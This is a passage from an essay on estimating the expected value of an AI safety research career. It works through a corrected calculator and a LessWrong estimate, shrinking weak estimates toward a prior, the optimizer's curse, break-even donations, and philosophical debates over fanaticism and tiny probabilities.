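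The calculator also discounts donations for a 29% chance that AGI arrives by the middle of the graduate's career, but it counts the full 3.6 years of the research career. The student argues that research needs no discount because the value of a lower risk doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. That is reasonable, but the amount of research a person has time to do does depend on it. Removing the discount would lower the headline figure from $5.1 million to $3.8 million a year, so the discount affects the result much less than the probability of catastrophe does.

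### The correction of May 2026

In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety told the student that the post misquoted the group twice. The first error was the 0.75% figure. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The 11 forecasters' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Some of the forecasters had been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined the group, but the five who hadn't gave a combined estimate of 14%.

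Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the recomputed result by 33, to about 57,000 lives or $226 million. The group also estimated a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. That figure arguably fits the calculator better, because the calculator's risk is also conditional on AGI. Its 0.2% for the catastrophe scenario is 0.75% of the 29% chance that AGI has arrived.

The student's second error was citing a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that AGI would arrive around 2033. No such forecast exists. The group's real forecast, Samotsvety (2023), gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, and the dates by which its eight forecasters thought AGI was 50% likely averaged 2041. They defined AGI as a system that could pass as human under hostile questioning when compared with a person in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts.

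Moving the date to 2041 changes the result little. The graduate's career grows from 3.6 years to 11.6, or from 1.7 years of average research to 8.1. But if the field keeps growing by 21% a year, its total research grows from 15,000 years to about 86,000, and the graduate's share falls by about a fifth. A user who lengthened the career without increasing the field's total research would get a result almost five times as high as before.

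An earlier date for the arrival of advanced AI can change the estimate far more. The Samotsvety member called the 2023 forecast outdated and recommended the AI Futures Project's timelines instead. In its November 2026 update, six months later, the project predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. If human research stops mattering then, someone who graduates in 2029 contributes nothing, whether the risk is 0.75% or 25%.

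The student added a notice about both errors and left the rest of the post unchanged. Claude had helped find the sources. The student warned that other numbers were probably wrong too and advised users to enter their own. The student still endorses the post as showing that even sceptical assumptions give these careers a very high minimum value. The Samotsvety member broadly agreed, saying that the other inputs were about right and the original result was conservative.

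It isn't really a minimum, though, because only some of the inputs are sceptical. Suppose the risk is 0.38%, each doubling of research removes 1% of it, the counterfactual share is 10%, and only the 8 billion people alive today count. The career then saves five lives, as many as a donor could save with $20,000. People could reasonably hold each of these views, although few hold all of them.

The student replies that holding so many of these sceptical views at once takes too much confidence. That is a good reply for an expected value, because someone who gives the sceptical inputs and the student's original inputs equal weight should average the two results, which gives about 850 lives. The sceptical inputs change the decision only for someone who is nearly sure of them.

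### The LessWrong estimate

The second estimate counts years of life instead of lives and makes no attempt to value later generations. Its formula is:

*life-years lost in an extinction × chance that the field reduces the risk × size of the reduction ÷ researchers ÷ years each one works*

The writer filled it in once with low values and once with best guesses, and called the second version the median estimate.

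| Input | Low case | Median case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years lost in an extinction | 83 billion | 500 billion | × 6 |
| Chance that the field reduces the risk | 1% | 50% | × 50 |
| Size of the reduction, in percentage points | 1 | 5 | × 5 |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 | × 4 |
| Years each one works | 20 | 5 | × 4 |
| Life-years saved per year of work | 40 | 1 million | about × 25,000 |

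At 40 years per life, a year of work saves one life in the low case and 25,000 in the median case. The writer assumed that a donor can save a life for £2,500, so a researcher in the median case would do as much good in a year as a donor who gives £62.5 million. In the low case, the researcher would do slightly less good than someone who gives £3,000 a year. Almost anyone choosing a career would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two cases.

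The writer also tried a high case in which everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, 10¹⁰⁰ years from now, while the population grows by 2% a year. The answer was too large for the calculator, and the writer dropped it.

The sixfold difference in life-years comes mostly from the date of extinction. In the low case, 8.3 billion people have 40 years left to live and extinction comes in 30 years, so each loses ten years. In the median case, they have 60 years left and extinction comes in ten, so each loses 50, and population growth adds another 89 billion life-years. The low case leaves out people born in the next 30 years, who would also die in the extinction. If 8.3 billion people are alive at that point, with 40 years left on average, the loss is 332 billion life-years, four times the low figure.

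A larger mistake is also possible, because the writer describes "a 5% reduction in risk" and then multiplies the lives at stake by 5%. This is correct only if the risk falls by five percentage points. If research removes 5% of a 10% risk, the risk falls by half a percentage point, and the median result drops from 1 million life-years to 100,000.

### From the average researcher to one more

Both versions divide the whole field's effect by the number of researchers, which gives the average contribution instead of the marginal one. If half as much research would have achieved 80% of the median case's reduction, and returns are logarithmic, another year of research adds 29% of the average (0.2 ÷ ln 2), or about 290,000 life-years.

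The estimate also leaves out replacement, the possibility that someone else would have done the work. Applying the student's 30% counterfactual share reduces the estimate from 290,000 life-years to about 87,000 and the matching donation from £62.5 million to £5.4 million. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that research does harm.

One reader asked whether most safety researchers work on existential risk, since many seem to work on making products safer. The writer replied that about 2,000 people were in the field and that anyone who thought only 200 of them did useful work could use that number instead. Using 200 raises the average for those researchers tenfold, but it doesn't change the expected value for a newcomer who has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming one of them.

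The two estimates count lives differently, so the table converts both to microdooms. It shows the reduction in risk from a year of work by an average researcher, before any adjustment for replacement.

| Estimate | Microdooms per year |
|---|---|
| LessWrong, low case | 0.0005 |
| Calculator, with a risk of 0.75% | 0.037 |
| Calculator, with a risk of 25% | 1.2 |
| LessWrong, median case | 2 |
| LessWrong, median case, for one more year of research | 0.6 |

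The corrected calculator's estimate and the adjusted LessWrong median differ by only a factor of two. This agreement is weak support for either, because both depend on guesses about the extent to which research reduces the risk, and people who read the same forums may well make similar guesses.

### Which inputs matter most?

The table ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the result when the others stay fixed. For the LessWrong estimate, each range runs from the writer's low value to the writer's median. For the calculator, the ranges use values a reasonable person might choose, so the order is only approximate.

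| Input | Estimate | Range | Moves the result by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Calculator | 0.38% to 25% | 66 | Forecasts |
| Chance that the field reduces the risk | LessWrong | 1% to 50% | 50 | Guess |
| People at stake | Calculator | 8 to 225 billion | 28 | Birth data, expert opinion and a moral choice |
| Reduction per doubling | Calculator | 1% to 10% | 10 | Guess |
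| Counterfactual share | Calculator | 10% to 100% | 10 | Judgement |
| Life-years lost | LessWrong | 83 to 500 billion | 6 | Population data and a guessed date |
| Size of the reduction | LessWrong | 1 to 5 points | 5 | Guess |
| Number of researchers | LessWrong | 2,500 to 10,000 | 4 | Rough count and a guess about growth |
| Years of research | LessWrong | 5 to 20 | 4 | Guess |
| Arrival of AGI | Calculator | 2031 to 2041 | 2.4 | Forecasts |
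| Newcomer's productivity | Calculator | 48% to 100% of average | 2.1 | Data on Norwegian academics |
| Current size of the field | Calculator | 1,100 to 2,200 | 2 | Count of organisations |
| Cost of saving a life | Calculator | $3,000 to $5,500 | 1.8 | Charity evaluations |
| Donation discount | Calculator | 0% to 26% | 1.4 | Forecasts and a guess |

The figure of 225 billion people at stake comes from the student's source for the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Experts put that risk at about 3% per century, and the student raised it to 2% per generation to be cautious. The number of people at stake would top the table by a huge margin if it included the astronomical populations that some philosophers consider possible. The arrival date of AGI would also rank much higher if its range included dates before the student graduates, because the result for those dates would be zero.

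The inputs with the best data are near the bottom. GiveWell has studied the cost of saving a life in detail, but the full range of its estimates changes the result less than twofold. Even if someone knew the calculator's last five inputs exactly, the ranges for the other four would still make its highest result almost 200,000 times its lowest.

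## Correcting for weak evidence and comparing careers

According to the 2026 calculator, a career in safety research does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to malaria charities. The case for malaria charities rests largely on randomised trials, while the calculator relies on several guesses. Someone who simply picks the option with the higher estimate treats both kinds of evidence as equally reliable.

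### Combining an estimate with a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that taking expected-value estimates at face value is a mistake. He points out that people already have some idea of how much good a typical action does, which statisticians call a prior. The more reliable a new estimate is, the more it should move the prior.

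The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate was already doing something similar in 2011. It added ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70. The first beer scores lower, though it may be better, because three reviews are weak evidence.

An estimate of a career's value has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky's method uses the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula. It applies when the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve:

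*corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × centre of the prior*

*w = (spread of prior)² ÷ [(spread of prior)² + (spread of errors)²]*

Spread here means the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of cases lie within one spread of the centre. The estimate gets half the weight if its errors have the same spread as the prior, and a fifth if their spread is twice as large.

Career estimates tend to be wrong by some factor, such as 10 or 100, so it makes sense to apply the formula to powers of ten. Let 1× be the good done by donating $5,000 a year to malaria charities. The calculator's $5.1 million is then about 1,000×, or three powers of ten. Suppose a student's prior for the careers open to them is centred on 1×, with a spread of one factor of ten, and that the estimate has an error of two factors of ten. The correction is:

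*w = 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2*

*corrected estimate = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 powers of ten, or about 4×*

This is the median, but an expected value requires the mean. The variance that remains after the correction is 0.8, so the mean is 10^(0.6 + 0.8 × ln 10 ÷ 2), or about 33×. The correction reduces the $5.1 million a year to about $20,000 at the median and $165,000 at the mean.

The table shows how the result depends on the reliability of the 1,000× estimate.

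| Likely error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3.2 | 80% | 250× | 430× |
| Factor of 10 | 50% | 32× | 120× |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | 4× | 33× |
| Factor of 1,000 | 10% | 2× | 22× |

When an estimate has an error of a factor of 100, raising it from 1,000× to 1,000,000× only quadruples the corrected result. Better evidence can raise the result by a similar amount. Four independent estimates of 1,000×, each with that same error, would together be as reliable as one estimate with an error of a factor of ten, and the mean would rise from 33× to 120×. The two estimates from 2026 can't be combined this way because they aren't independent.

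Many people try to be careful by dividing their estimate by a round number, such as 10. Karnofsky objects that the size of this discount is usually unrelated to how weak the estimate is. In the student's case, the right divisor is about 30 for the mean and 250 for the median.

### Where does the prior come from?

Choosing a prior means choosing a group to compare the career with. The student could use all careers, the careers of people who try hard to do good, or only careers in research. Nobody has measured the average good done in any of these groups or how much it varies from person to person. GiveWell describes its own prior as unusually pessimistic, because it assumes a charity falls far short of its promises until strong evidence shows otherwise.

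The corrected mean depends heavily on the spread of the student's prior. With a spread of half a power of ten, the mean is about 3×. With a spread of two powers of ten, it is about 6,300×, which is higher than the original estimate. Such a wide prior assigns a meaningful probability to careers worth a million times as much as the typical one, and these dominate the mean. Two people who agree on the calculator could therefore get corrected means that differ by a factor of 2,000.

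The shape of the prior is also open to dispute. Karnofsky's charts use a bell curve on an ordinary scale and an estimate ten standard deviations above the mean. Such a prior puts the chance of a true value that high at about 1 in 10²³, which would practically rule out successes such as the eradication of smallpox. The student's prior is a bell curve over powers of ten, which makes extreme values more likely. It gives a career about a 1 in 700 chance of being worth more than 1,000×, but only a one in a billion chance of being worth more than 1,000,000×. The number of extreme successes in history suggests that even this is too strict, and a prior that allows more of them would shrink high estimates less.

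The correction can also count the same doubts twice. If an estimator chose low inputs because the result seemed too good to be true, the estimate already contains part of the prior. The student who built the 2026 calculator deliberately chose cautious inputs, so its estimate probably contains some of the prior too.

Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky in 2011, accepted the need for a prior and illustrated it with IQ tests. Someone who scores 150 on one test should expect a lower score on the next, because the average is 100. But Ord stressed that this is an argument for calculating expected value correctly, and that people should still choose the option with the highest expected value. Amodei thought this missed the practical difficulty. He compared such explicit calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is possible in principle but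 would go badly in practice. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula, which he used mainly to show how large the correction can be.

### One long chain or many separate considerations?

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes another way to limit the influence of weak estimates. Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows, as in a chained estimate. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions, giving limited weight to an uncertain perspective however large its numbers. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another therefore counts no more than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

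A student who thinks this way might consider the chained estimate, their own record in similar work, how useful their skills would be if they left the field, and the advice of experienced researchers. If everything except the estimate pointed to another career, they would probably choose it.

Karnofsky mainly argues that one bad estimate can invalidate the result of multiplying a chain of them. The economist Robin Hanson based a case for cryonics on ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50–80%. If the true probability of one of them were 1 in 100,000, the case would fail. Good forecasting systems combine several models, and if one disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, its builders would suspect a coding error.

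Some options really are thousands of times better than others, though, and limiting the weight of large numbers can make us undervalue them. Karnofsky says he at first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because it seemed to rest on a naive chain of logic. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, since it exposes assumptions and produces new ideas. He prefers to use it to explore a question, and to use cluster thinking to make the final choice. That seems sensible for career estimates too. A result of 1,000× is a good reason to look seriously at AI safety research, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything else.

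### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased estimate can be too high when it is chosen for being the highest. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a student compares ten equally good careers, using estimates with independent errors. On average, the highest estimate will exceed that career's true value by 1.54 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate). With three careers, it will exceed the true value by 0.85 standard errors.

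If the typical error is a factor of 100, then 1.54 standard errors is about three powers of ten. The highest estimate among ten careers that are each worth 1× would therefore be about 1,200×. A student who saw only that estimate might think they had found an extraordinary career.

The effect occurs even when some careers are better than others. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen career's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best career, and its true value is at most as high, so it is overestimated by at least as much. The best career's error averages zero, so the chosen career's error averages zero or more.

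Larger differences between the careers make the curse weaker, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In one example, three options are spaced one standard error apart. They originally put the average overestimate at 0.22 standard errors, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. A person in that situation would choose the best option 73% of the time.

The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. Estimates for two jobs in AI safety depend on the same guess about the risk of catastrophe, so overestimating that risk raises both without favouring either job. This helps much less when comparing AI safety with malaria work, because the largest guesses affect only the AI safety estimate.

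The curse makes people too optimistic about the result of their choice, but doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the highest one is still the best bet. But that changes when some are much less reliable than others, as the blogger titotal showed with a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*.

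In the simulation, a donor chooses among 30 projects whose true effects have a spread of 100 lives. The estimates are off by about 50 lives for the 15 well-studied projects and about 200 for the 15 speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, although speculative projects were no better on average. Funding the well-studied project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the project with the highest estimate overall.

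Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same one Karnofsky proposed, which is to combine each estimate with a prior. With a prior centred on zero, this multiplies the estimates for well-studied projects by 0.8 and those for speculative projects by 0.2. The donor in titotal's simulation did better with this correction than with any of the simpler rules. Anyone who has combined every estimate with a suitable prior doesn't need a further discount for the optimizer's curse.

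The simulation worked well because its designer knew the true spreads. For real careers, both spreads are guesses, and a bad correction could make the ranking worse. Giving up on numbers doesn't help. Coverage Critic (2019), an essay on the curse in philanthropy, notes that informal judgements also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

### A model that applies a prior throughout

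Michael Dickens, a donor in effective altruism, built this correction into a model for choosing between causes. Each user enters a range for every input, and a spreadsheet combines the resulting estimate with a prior that has a spread of half an order of magnitude. Value is measured relative to the direct benefit of cash transfers to poor households. *On Priors* (Dickens, 2016) suggests that people disagree about causes partly because they demand different amounts of evidence.

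Before the correction, AI safety research looked about 100 times as good as campaigning for animals. Afterwards, campaigning for animals looked about twice as good as AI safety research, because the estimate for AI safety was much less certain. AI safety research was still estimated to be about 10,000 times as valuable as cash transfers. That estimate assumed a prior centred on 100 for effects on the far future, and it fell to 119 times when every prior was centred on 1.

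In the first version of the results, persuading AI researchers to care about animals surprisingly ranked highest, but an arithmetic mistake had inflated its estimate by several powers of ten. With the mistake fixed, it fell slightly below AI safety research. The optimizer's curse makes such cases likely, because a large error in an option's favour is one of the easiest ways for it to reach the top of a ranking. When an estimate puts one option far ahead, it makes sense to check that option's arithmetic first.

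### Using the same assumptions on both sides

A comparison between careers is only fair if both estimates use the same assumptions. If an estimate for research counts future generations, the estimate for malaria donations should count them too, since children who survive will have descendants and may change their societies. In Dickens's model, the far-future effects of cash transfers were about 1,000 times as large as the direct ones. That figure is very uncertain, but counting far-future effects only for AI safety would exaggerate the difference between the two estimates.

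Many of the hardest guesses cancel when the alternatives are similar.

| Alternative to safety research | Guesses that mostly cancel | Guesses that still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to safety research | Size of the AI risk, effect of research, value of the future | Cost of a researcher, own ability, whether people or money are scarcer |
| AI policy work | Size of the AI risk, value of the future | Effect of policy compared with research, chance of getting a post |
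| Work on another existential risk | Value of the future | Size of each risk, how much each field can achieve, how crowded it is |
| Global health | Almost none | All of the above, and whether future people count |

For example, suppose AI poses a 10% risk and another danger poses a 1% risk. Each doubling of effort removes 5% of either risk, and the total effort is 10,000 researcher-years for AI and 1,000 for the other danger. One more year of work then averts 0.74 microdooms in either field. Working on the smaller risk is just as good a choice because its field is less crowded, and the student can compare the two without knowing how many people might live in the future.

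Policy work addresses the same risk as safety research, so the choice between them depends mostly on what one more person could achieve in each. The leaders at the February 2026 summit ranked policy above technical research as a use of extra resources.

### How much would a donor have to give?

Someone who is convinced by the case for AI safety but could earn a high salary should ask how much they would have to donate to safety research, not to malaria charities. This is the break-even donation:

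*cost of funding a researcher for a year × (research added by a year of your own work ÷ research added by a year of funding)*

80,000 Hours has used a cost of about $100,000 a year per worker when comparing causes, and the Oxford Prioritisation Project used $1.8 million for a MIRI researcher's whole career. Salaries are only part of the cost. In 2019, for example, MIRI planned to spend about half its budget on research staff.

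Suppose a year of funding costs $200,000. If money is scarce, a new researcher might add 0.3 years of research for each year they work, while each funded year adds 0.8, because good candidates are waiting for funding. The break-even donation is then $200,000 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or $75,000 a year. If good people are scarce, the researcher might add a full year while each funded year adds only 0.1. The break-even donation is then $2 million a year.

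Some software engineers could donate $75,000 a year, but very few people could donate $2 million. The decision therefore depends on whether the field lacks people or money, and on whether this person is the kind it lacks. In a 2018 survey, organisations in effective altruism valued a junior hire at about $450,000 over three years and a senior one at $3 million, so the break-even donation would be about $150,000 a year for a junior person and $1 million for a senior one. The figures are old, and employers may overvalue people they have already chosen to hire, but the gap between junior and senior staff fits the more recent evidence that experienced people are scarcer than beginners.

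### The 1-in-10-billion yardstick

The 2015 calculator came with a suggested way to judge a result quickly, without comparing it to any particular career. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive today, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so an average person's share of it is about 1 in 10 billion. If someone's chance of averting a catastrophe through a career in AI safety is much lower than that, they can probably find a better use for their share.

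Almost every estimate passes this test. A career that averts one microdoom averts 10,000 times the yardstick. Even the 2026 calculator, with its original risk of 0.75%, gives a career total of 0.019 microdooms, which is 190 times the yardstick.

The test is easy to pass partly because most people considering a research career have far more influence than the average person. They tend to be well educated, live in rich countries and have many other ways to do good. Someone with 1,000 times the average influence should compare their result with 1 in 10 million, or 0.1 microdooms, and the calculator's original figure would fail that test. Failing can show that a career is a poor choice, but passing doesn't show that it is the best one available.

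### When a cheap trial is worth more than a better estimate

None of these comparisons is much help in predicting how good a particular person would be at research. Suppose a student is choosing between safety research and a job in AI policy. The policy job would be worth 10 units over ten years. Research would be worth 30 if the student turned out to be good at it, which the student thinks is 30% likely, and 2 if not. A trial, such as a short research project, would correctly show whether the student is good at research 80% of the time.

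| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the policy job | 10 |
| Go into research | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4 |
| Do the trial, then choose | 0.24 × 30 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.62 × 10 = 13.7 |
| Do a trial that is always right, then choose | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 |

In the third row, there is a 24% chance that the student is good at research and the trial shows it, and a 14% chance that the trial is misleadingly positive. In the other 62% of cases, the result is negative and the student takes the policy job. The trial raises the expected value by 3.3 units. If it takes three months, it uses 2.5% of the ten years, which lowers the expected value by about 0.3 units.

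Now suppose the student spends the three months working out a better estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the probability turns out to be half what they thought, both jobs are worth half as much and the choice stays the same. Because information has value only if it might change what a person does, the new estimate would be worth nothing for this decision, although it could matter a lot for a choice between AI safety and global health.

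Karnofsky's 2014 essay makes the related criticism that the few numbers dominating a long chain are often the hardest to learn about, so people keep debating them when they could be testing something else. In the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader recommends putting the most effort into testing whichever option looks best, since its estimate is the most likely to be too high.

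For AI safety, a test could be a few weeks reproducing a published result, a course such as ARENA, or a fellowship. Doing the work is probably more informative than applying for it, since applications to MATS predicted later ratings poorly. A student can make the test more useful by deciding beforehand what result would make them choose the other job.

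## Whether expected value should guide the choice when probabilities are tiny

Even a promising student who goes into AI safety research will almost certainly never prevent a catastrophe. The expected value of the career can still be high, because a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can have a large expected value. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should make decisions that way. How far their doubts apply to a career in AI safety depends partly on how small the chance is.

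### How tiny are the chances?

A career that averts ten microdooms has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. People act on smaller chances than that. Most drivers wear a seat belt on a 500-mile trip, although their chance of dying is a few in a million. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The 2026 calculator's original figure, 0.019 microdooms, is about 1 in 53 million. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* uses the comparison with voting to defend this kind of work.

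*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects to the comparison with seat belts. A driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, so wearing a belt may be a policy against that much larger risk. Wearing a belt also takes almost no effort and voting takes an hour, while a career takes decades. The examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth some effort, but not that it justifies a large sacrifice.

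A better defence is the earlier result that a career can look good even if only people alive today count. But a career that averts only 0.0001 microdooms, a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing catastrophe, saves less than one present life in expectation. It can then compete with malaria donations only if the future might hold an astronomical number of people. If the chance of such a future is 1 in 10,000, the career's value comes from a 1 in 100 trillion chance that it prevents catastrophe and the future is that large.

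### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a robber who has forgotten his gun and has to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The robber claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the robber has them and would keep a promise to use them at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The robber then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and gives up the wallet.

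Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain modest good. Pascal could try to avoid it by trusting bigger promises less. He does this with money earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the robber a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. But this protects him from every offer only if his trust always shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow, and it's hard to see why it should.

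*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who claims no magical powers. He asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the minuscule chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future, which is closer to some arguments for reducing existential risk. A safety researcher with a one-in-a-million chance is still in a very different position from Pascal, because the researcher's chance is 10 billion times as large as Pascal's and has at least some evidence behind it. But someone who defends a 1 in 100 trillion chance by pointing to the size of the future is in much the same position as Pascal.

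### Why every rule has an unwelcome result

A rule for refusing the mugger is surprisingly hard to write. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years if the person accepts another 0.1% cut in the chance, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

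Each swap seems good, but the whole series seems terrible. That leaves three kinds of rule:

- A reckless rule accepts every swap. This is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- A timid rule rejects at least one swap, even though the chance falls only slightly and the prize could be as large as anyone likes.
- A non-transitive rule accepts that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

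Recklessness causes a problem in the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that takes one flip, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Each possible length adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ...), so the total is infinite. By expected value, the game is therefore better than any prize it can give, and a player who has just won should always give up the winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for reckless rules that don't use expected value. They also show that a reckless person who accepts some very modest principles must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

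The timid alternative also has problems. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly better, since if the machine works, it will probably save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives can make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% has to reject one of these improvements.

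The simplest timid rule puts a ceiling on how good the world can be. If enough good lives in distant galaxies already put the total near that ceiling, ending poverty on Earth would hardly count. Such a rule can even favour long shots. In a near-perfect society whose historians can't quite rule out a horrific past, the rule might favour an action that helps a few people only if the horrors happened over one that helps everyone if they didn't, because only a horrific past would leave much room below the ceiling.

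Giving up transitivity also has a serious drawback. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money.

Beckstead and Thomas show that no rule handles arbitrarily small chances well, but their result doesn't settle what to do about a chance of 1 in 100,000. A person who rejects fanaticism can still set the cap on value high enough, or the cut-off for ignoring small chances low enough, to take an ordinary career estimate into account.

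### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain but modest benefit. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or to fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, even to him. But he gives little weight to such intuitions because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance.

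He then tries to show that rejecting fanaticism is worse. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. If they would give up saving one person for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion, then multiplying the numbers of people by 1,000 reverses their choice, although the two decisions have the same structure. If they would refuse that chance however small the certain benefit was, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where any benefit at the higher one, even curing a headache, is at least as good as saving a trillion people at the lower one.

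Wilkinson also argues that if extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it, the best choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change. A donor might have to study Egyptology before choosing a charity, which seems ridiculous.

These are strong objections to a ceiling on value. They are weaker reasons to fund the exotic research, because Wilkinson's own view implies that a donor should let a billion people die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a good enough future, which is at least as hard to accept. Someone who finds every option absurd can reasonably be unsure which to accept.

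### Monton's case for ignoring the smallest chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. He argues that because people live only once, they have good reason to avoid choices that will very probably make their lives go badly. He would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game for prizes in dollars. Each possible flip adds $1 to the game's expected value, so he counts the first 50 and ignores the rest, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

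Others have chosen very different thresholds. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions two from the French Enlightenment. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons. The table shows what each threshold would mean for a career.

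| Threshold | 10 microdooms | 1 microdoom | 0.019 microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count | Count |

Even the calculator's lowest figure is about 40 million times Monton's threshold, so his rule, which would stop Pascal from paying the mugger, would not stop anyone from becoming a safety researcher.

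Wilkinson replies that living only once is a reason for caution about one's own life, but not about the good of the world. Many people make moral decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This reasoning is strongest when the long shots are independent. AI safety researchers are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so their successes and failures won't average out.

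A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. In a lottery with a quadrillion tickets and a different prize for each, every prize is extremely unlikely, but ignoring all of them would be silly. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the usual ways of handling such cases either bring back fanaticism or produce circular preferences. Another version of the rule ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the unlikely extremes. Kosonen thinks it handles these cases better, but a trader could still get someone who follows it to pay for something they could have kept for free.

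Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues for ignoring some small chances for a different reason, that nobody can estimate them. Suppose a mugger promises $1 billion tomorrow for a wallet containing $1, and a second mugger might turn up later offering $2 billion. Handing over the wallet now is the better bet only if the first offer is more than twice as likely to pay as the second. Nobody has evidence precise enough to compare two such chances, so ignoring both is reasonable. A known 1 in a billion chance, as in a fair lottery, would still count.

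This applies to careers more directly than Monton's threshold does, because no one has evidence that can distinguish one microdoom from a tenth of one. But ignorance isn't always a reason to round a tiny probability down to zero. If a missile might have a 1 in a billion chance of stopping an asteroid, or no chance at all, firing it in vain would be a much smaller mistake than holding it back and letting everyone die. Rethink Priorities finds rounding down more acceptable when the act could also do harm, since a mistake in either direction could then be serious.

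### One person's chance or the whole field's?

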